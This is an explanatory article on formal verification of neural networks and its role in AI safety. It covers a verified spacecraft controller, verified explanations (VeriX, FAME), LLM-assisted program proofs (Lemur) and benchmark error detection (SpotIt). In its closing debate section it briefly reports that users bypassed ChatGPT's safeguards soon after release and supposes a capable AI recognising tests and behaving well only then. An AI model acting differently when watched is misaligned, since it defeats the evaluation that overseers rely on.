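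The exact statement is narrower than the everyday one because it covers users who exaggerate but not those who understate or who split one job into several. Each proof also covers only one set of jobs. A proof for many sets at once would have to compare the scheduler's decisions on honest and false reports, which requires two copies of the network in the query. Wu and colleagues leave that for future work.

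### Docking a spacecraft

For a controller, the requirement usually concerns a whole sequence of actions. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues, including Wu, studied a network that steers one spacecraft towards another. The craft must eventually dock and never exceed a speed limit that tightens as it approaches. In simulation, one small network docked every time but kept to the speed limit in only 30% of runs.

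The direct way to verify this is to put one copy of the network into the query for every time step. Docking took at least 50 steps on average, which makes such a query too large. Mandal and colleagues instead train a second network, the certificate V, which gives every state of the craft (its position and velocity) a number. For two thresholds α > β and a small positive ε, they verify three conditions:

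- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state where V is at most β and the craft has not docked, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

The craft starts at or below β, and V then falls at every step, so the craft can never reach an unsafe state. Because V has a minimum, it cannot fall forever, so the craft must eventually dock. Each condition involves only one time step, so Marabou can check it. When Marabou finds a counterexample, the method adds nearby states to the training data and retrains both networks until no counterexample remains.

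A basic version of the method produced a verified certificate in only one trial. Mandal and colleagues then fixed V's value in the goal and unsafe regions and chained five certificates, which let them cover starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis in under six hours. The controller had 40 hidden neurons and each certificate had 60. The guarantee puts only a loose limit on how long docking takes, because with ε = 10⁻⁷, V could need ten million steps to fall by 1.

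The proof also assumes a model of the physics, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, which approximate how one craft moves relative to another in orbit:

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

Here x and y give the position, dots mark rates of change, Fₓ and F_y are the thrusts, m is the mass (12 kg) and n is the orbit's rate of rotation. The equations are linear, which keeps the query manageable. They describe motion in two dimensions with constant mass, and the controller receives the exact position and velocity. The proof covers the craft's motion only at discrete time steps, not between them. It also doesn't cover sensor errors or a faulty thruster, which would need a different model and a new proof.

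### From requirements to vectors

Even when a requirement is clear, someone has to translate it into the numbers that the network receives. In the Marabou 2.0 paper, Wu and colleagues call this the embedding gap. People state requirements in terms of the problem, while verifiers need conditions on normalised vectors, which are lists of numbers rescaled to a standard range. Suppose a network receives distances from 0 to 10,000 metres, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rule about aircraft within 500 metres then becomes a condition on values up to 0.05. If an engineer types 0.5 by mistake, the verifier will correctly check a different rule, one about aircraft within 5,000 metres.

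The translation can also change the meaning even when nobody makes a mistake. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input encoded as 1 or 0. Listing the two values separately requires much more computation as the number of such inputs grows, so people usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, which corresponds to neither answer.

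One response is Vehicle, a specification language by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), three of whom also worked on Marabou 2.0. Users write the requirement in terms of the problem and specify how the problem's quantities convert to the network's inputs. Vehicle's compiler turns this into queries for a verifier, by default Marabou. Vehicle can also export the proved property to Agda, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, where users can build it into a proof about the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues used Vehicle to prove that a simple car controller stays on the road. They call this "a toy scenario", since a real car has far more complicated surroundings and other goals.

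As of early 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues knew of no other language that addressed the embedding gap. The main alternative, CAISAR, worked with more verifiers and could handle statements about several networks at once. Most verifiers still relied on VNN-LIB, the competition's standard format, which had no formal definition of what its statements meant. VNN-LIB could refer to only one network at a time, and writing the one-line robustness formula in it took a couple of thousand lines for a small image.

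A better language makes it easier to write a requirement correctly, but users still have to know what to require and for which inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. The most common substitute is a small region around each training example, so the property being specified is again local robustness.

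## What does verification add to other ways of making AI trustworthy?

A verifier can be useful even when nobody can specify everything a model should do, or when the model is far too large to verify. Several projects in Wu's programme of combining automated reasoning with machine learning use a verifier for narrower tasks than proving a whole model safe. The verifier may show which parts of an input determined a prediction, check a language model's suggestion, or find mistakes in a benchmark.

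### Explanations with a proof

LIME and Anchors, two popular tools for explaining a classifier's answer, look for the parts of the input that mattered most, but they cannot guarantee that they have found them. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives the example of a model that diagnoses skin diseases. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, an explanation that lists only the lesions would hide the model's bias. Min Wu led this work, and Haoze Wu is the second author.

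Their system, VeriX, finds a set of input features that provably fixes the prediction. In an image, the features are pixels. Let x be the image, f the network and A the set of pixels in the explanation. The guarantee covers every altered image x′:

if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each pixel i in A, and |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for each other pixel j, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

For a classifier, δ is 0, so the label cannot change. For a network that outputs a quantity, δ is the largest change the user will tolerate. The set of all pixels always meets this condition, so VeriX also requires the explanation A to be minimal, meaning that if any pixel in A could vary along with those outside it, the prediction could change by more than δ.

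VeriX goes through the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, it uses the verifier to check whether the prediction could change if that pixel and all the pixels already left out of the explanation varied by up to ε while the rest stayed fixed. If the prediction could not change, VeriX leaves the pixel out too. Otherwise, it adds the pixel to the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample is an altered image that gets a different label.

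The order in which VeriX releases inputs can change the length of the explanation. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when the score s = 2.5 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is positive, all three inputs are 0, and ε is 1. VeriX can release x₁ first, because the score can then fall only to 0.5. Releasing x₂ or x₃ as well could lower it to −0.5, so both stay in the explanation. If VeriX starts with x₂ and x₃, it can release both, and only x₁ stays. Both explanations are minimal, but the first is twice as long. VeriX therefore begins with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least. Finding the shortest possible explanation would usually take too much computation.

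VeriX, which used Marabou for its checks, explained handwritten digits with an average of 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 495 for Anchors and 433 for LIME. Its explanations often included black background pixels, because white pixels there could turn a 2 into a 0 or a 3. VeriX was much slower, averaging 175 seconds for a digit and 854 seconds for a traffic sign, while the other two tools took less than half a minute.

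Min Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors' explanations by combining each one with 1,000 other images. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations kept the same label across all 1,000. This test changed the images more than VeriX's guarantees allow. VeriX let the remaining pixels vary by at most 5% for digits and 0.5% for signs, so its own explanations might also fail on a completely new background.

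The choice of ε affects what the explanation means. For one image of a 0, no change of up to 1% could alter the label, so at that setting no pixel was necessary and the explanation was empty. An explanation also lists only the pixels that suffice and doesn't describe how the network combines them.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents the successor, VeriX+, which is faster and often gives shorter explanations. VeriX+ checks pixels in batches. If half of the remaining pixels can vary together without changing the label, a single check releases them all; otherwise, VeriX+ splits that half and tries again. It checks the most likely wrong labels first and uses bound propagation to decide which pixels to try releasing first. For one network that reads traffic signs, these changes cut the average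 time from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels. For a network that reads digits, the time fell from 439 to 42 seconds, but the explanations were only about 5% shorter.

Networks were more likely to be wrong when their explanations were long. On another digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the network was right and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence could tell right answers from wrong ones with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a statistical pattern, so a long explanation doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, even though each explanation is backed by a proof. Measuring explanation size also takes far longer than reading off the network's confidence.

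### Explanations without an exact solver

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object in *FAME* that exact solvers such as Marabou do not scale to large networks and run only on ordinary processors. Shahaf Bassan and Guy Katz co-wrote both *FAME* and the Marabou 2.0 paper. Boumazouza and colleagues also consider VeriX's method circular, because to choose a good order it needs to know which pixels matter, which is what the explanation should reveal.

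FAME uses bound propagation to release many pixels at once. It bounds how much each pixel could reduce the predicted label's lead over a rival label, and adds up these amounts. In the three-input example, "yes" has a lead of 2.5, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ can reduce it by up to 2, 1 and 1. Checking each input separately isn't enough, because each is harmless alone but together they can push the score down to −1.5. Any set of inputs whose reductions total less than 2.5 can vary freely. The largest such set is x₂ and x₃, which leaves x₁ as the explanation.

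When there are several rival labels, finding the largest set is hard, so FAME adds the pixels with the smallest effects first. It then computes new bounds with a limit on how many more pixels may vary, and repeats until it can add no more. The table shows average explanation sizes and times. In the last column, VeriX+ uses Marabou to shorten FAME's explanation until it is minimal.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
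|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

FAME alone was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Like VeriX+, it guarantees that the prediction cannot change, but it may keep unnecessary pixels in the explanation because its bounds can be too loose to show that a pixel can be left out, even when Marabou could show it. Its explanations can still be shorter than VeriX+'s because minimal explanations vary in length.

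Min Wu and colleagues had already tried replacing Marabou with bound propagation in VeriX, and the digit explanations grew from 181 to 331 pixels. FAME's improvement therefore comes from how it uses the bounds. Boumazouza and colleagues used FAME to explain a ResNet, a deeper kind of image network, where they consider exact methods impractical.

### Checking a language model's suggestions

A verifier can also check a model's output without analysing the model itself, so the model's size doesn't matter. *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) uses language models to help prove properties of ordinary computer programs.

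One of their examples is a program that sets x to 0 and adds 4 on every pass through a loop. The task is to prove that x never equals 30. In a 2023 software verification competition, 19 of 24 tools failed to prove it. One standard approach is induction, which tries to show that if a property holds on one pass, it also holds on the next. This doesn't work for "x is not 30", because 26 satisfies that property but adding 4 gives 30. It does work for "x is divisible by 4", which stays true when 4 is added and also rules out 30.

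An invariant is a condition that holds whenever the program reaches a certain line. Finding a useful invariant takes insight, while checking one is more mechanical. Lemur therefore uses a language model to propose invariants and a conventional verifier to check them.

The verifier has to show that the proposed invariant is true on every run and that the property follows from it. Suppose the language model proposes that x always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This would rule out 30, but x starts at 0, so the proposal is false and Lemur cannot use it. If the model proposes that x is always even, the proposal is true but doesn't rule out 30, so Lemur prompts the model for a stronger invariant.

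A wrong proposal can waste time, but it cannot produce a false proof as long as the verifier is sound. Haoze Wu and colleagues prove this, and also prove that Lemur never wrongly reports that a property fails. Treating a proposal as true can only rule out some of the program's possible runs, so any violation in the remaining runs is real. A false proposal can even be useful if it is true throughout some runs and false throughout the others, because Lemur can then try to prove the property separately for each group.

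Lemur with GPT-4 solved 107 of 133 small programs with one loop each, within a time limit of ten minutes. ESBMC, the verifier Lemur used, solved 68 on its own within the same limit. Code2Inv, an earlier system that learns to propose invariants, solved 92 with a limit of an hour.

Wu and colleagues also chose 47 competition programs that neither ESBMC nor UAutomizer, another leading verifier, could solve in ten minutes. Lemur with GPT-4 solved 25 in up to 15 minutes each, while each verifier alone solved one. Choosing programs that the verifiers had failed on exaggerates Lemur's advantage, but even in 12 hours, ESBMC solved only four and UAutomizer two. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Lemur solved 14, so the quality of the proposals mattered.

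The 47 programs were also short, with fewer than 150 words and symbols each. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Lemur did not yet help much with complex properties of real-world C libraries, but they expect it to improve as language models and verifiers improve. Better language models alone may not be enough, because the verifiers sometimes failed even when they had a strong invariant.

### Finding mistakes in a benchmark

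Many companies use language models to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Benchmarks usually score these systems by running the generated query and a human-written reference query on one test database, and count the answer as correct if the results match. But different queries can give the same result by chance. For example, a query for customers with an ID above 1 and a query for those with an ID above 2 will match on any database that has no customer with ID 2.

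SpotIt, a tool from a team that includes Wu, searches for a database on which the two queries return different results. It translates both queries into constraints and uses an SMT solver to check whether their results can differ (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, *SPOTIT*, 2025). If the solver finds such a database, SpotIt runs both queries on it to confirm the difference. Between 93% and 96% of the databases passed this check, depending on the system under test.

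Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems and 1,533 questions from BIRD, a widely used benchmark. The systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the leader dropped from 71.3% to 58.8% and into third place. Klopfenstein and colleagues then tried each database on every system's queries, including those for which the solver had found no difference. This lowered accuracy by up to one more point.

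However, the lower figures measure agreement with the reference, and the reference may be wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems gave queries that passed the original test but differed from the reference on some other database. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected these cases and found that the reference was wrong in 31, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

In one faulty case, the task was to find the youngest patient with an abnormal result on a certain blood test. The reference query should have excluded patients marked "-" or "+-", but because of a logic error it excluded only those marked "-". On BIRD's database, the reference and the generated query returned the same date of birth. SpotIt found a database with a single patient, marked "+-", for whom the reference returned a date of birth and the generated query correctly returned nothing. The solver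 can show that two queries differ, but a person still has to decide which one answers the question.

SpotIt can also miss differences, because it considers only databases with at most five rows in each table. This limit may matter little for BIRD, since raising it beyond three rows revealed few new differences for the leading system. SpotIt also reports no difference when it times out or cannot translate a query. It could translate between 94% and 97% of the relevant query pairs from BIRD. On Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark, it could translate only 51% of the pairs for GPT-5 and 61% for another system. The lower scores may therefore still overstate how often the systems' queries agree with the reference.

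### Should AI systems come with safety guarantees?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want verification to have a much larger role. They compare safety-critical AI with aircraft and nuclear power plants, and argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show quantitative evidence of safety. They doubt that testing alone can provide this evidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

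Their proposal combines a verifier with a specification, which states what effects are acceptable, and a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The world model is necessary because harm usually depends on what happens after the system produces an output. Most of the queries in Wu's work relate only a network's inputs to its outputs. One exception is the spacecraft proof Wu co-wrote, where the equations of motion act as a world model.

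Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. The first is that a guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably stays safe in the model for n steps will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This guarantee can weaken quickly. If ε is one in a thousand, it falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps. Their second reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them.

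In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gives his personal view that proposals like this promise too much. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and likes formal verification, but considers even a language model with a few billion parameters far too large to verify formally. All the networks in the 2025 verification competition were far smaller, which supports his point.

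Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a proof is irrelevant to real models if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. This is too strong, because a proof still holds if its margin is larger than the rounding error.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly avoid the size problem by allowing the verifier to check a system's outputs. Lemur does this on a small scale. But checking an output still requires a specification and, often, a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality, and argues that it would be better to use that time to ask directly what could go wrong and why.

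Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, that machines for making DNA should require a proof that the DNA is safe for humans. According to Hatfield-Dodds, this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This would be much easier to specify but would guarantee much less, because the machine might still make a harmful sequence that it wasn't designed to exclude.

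The objection is therefore stronger for some uses than for others. Lemur needs a model of how a C program runs, and the rules of the language largely provide one. The spacecraft proof relies on well-understood physics. But whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person and their situation, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this would be very hard to specify.

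The two sides agree more about using AI to write verified software. Hatfield-Dodds supports this but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. Machine learning will still do some tasks better than conventional software, and people can turn an AI tool into an agent by running it in a loop. Like Dalrymple and colleagues, Hatfield-Dodds favours a portfolio of methods.

Clark Barrett, Wu's doctoral adviser, is among Dalrymple's co-authors, but Wu is not. Wu's papers on explanations, programs and SQL claim only that particular checks are sound within stated limits and useful in practice. They don't claim that anyone can prove a general-purpose AI system safe, and they take no position on extinction risk or regulation. Klopfenstein and colleagues suggest running verification and testing in parallel to find differences between queries sooner, and none of these papers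 presents verification as a replacement for testing.
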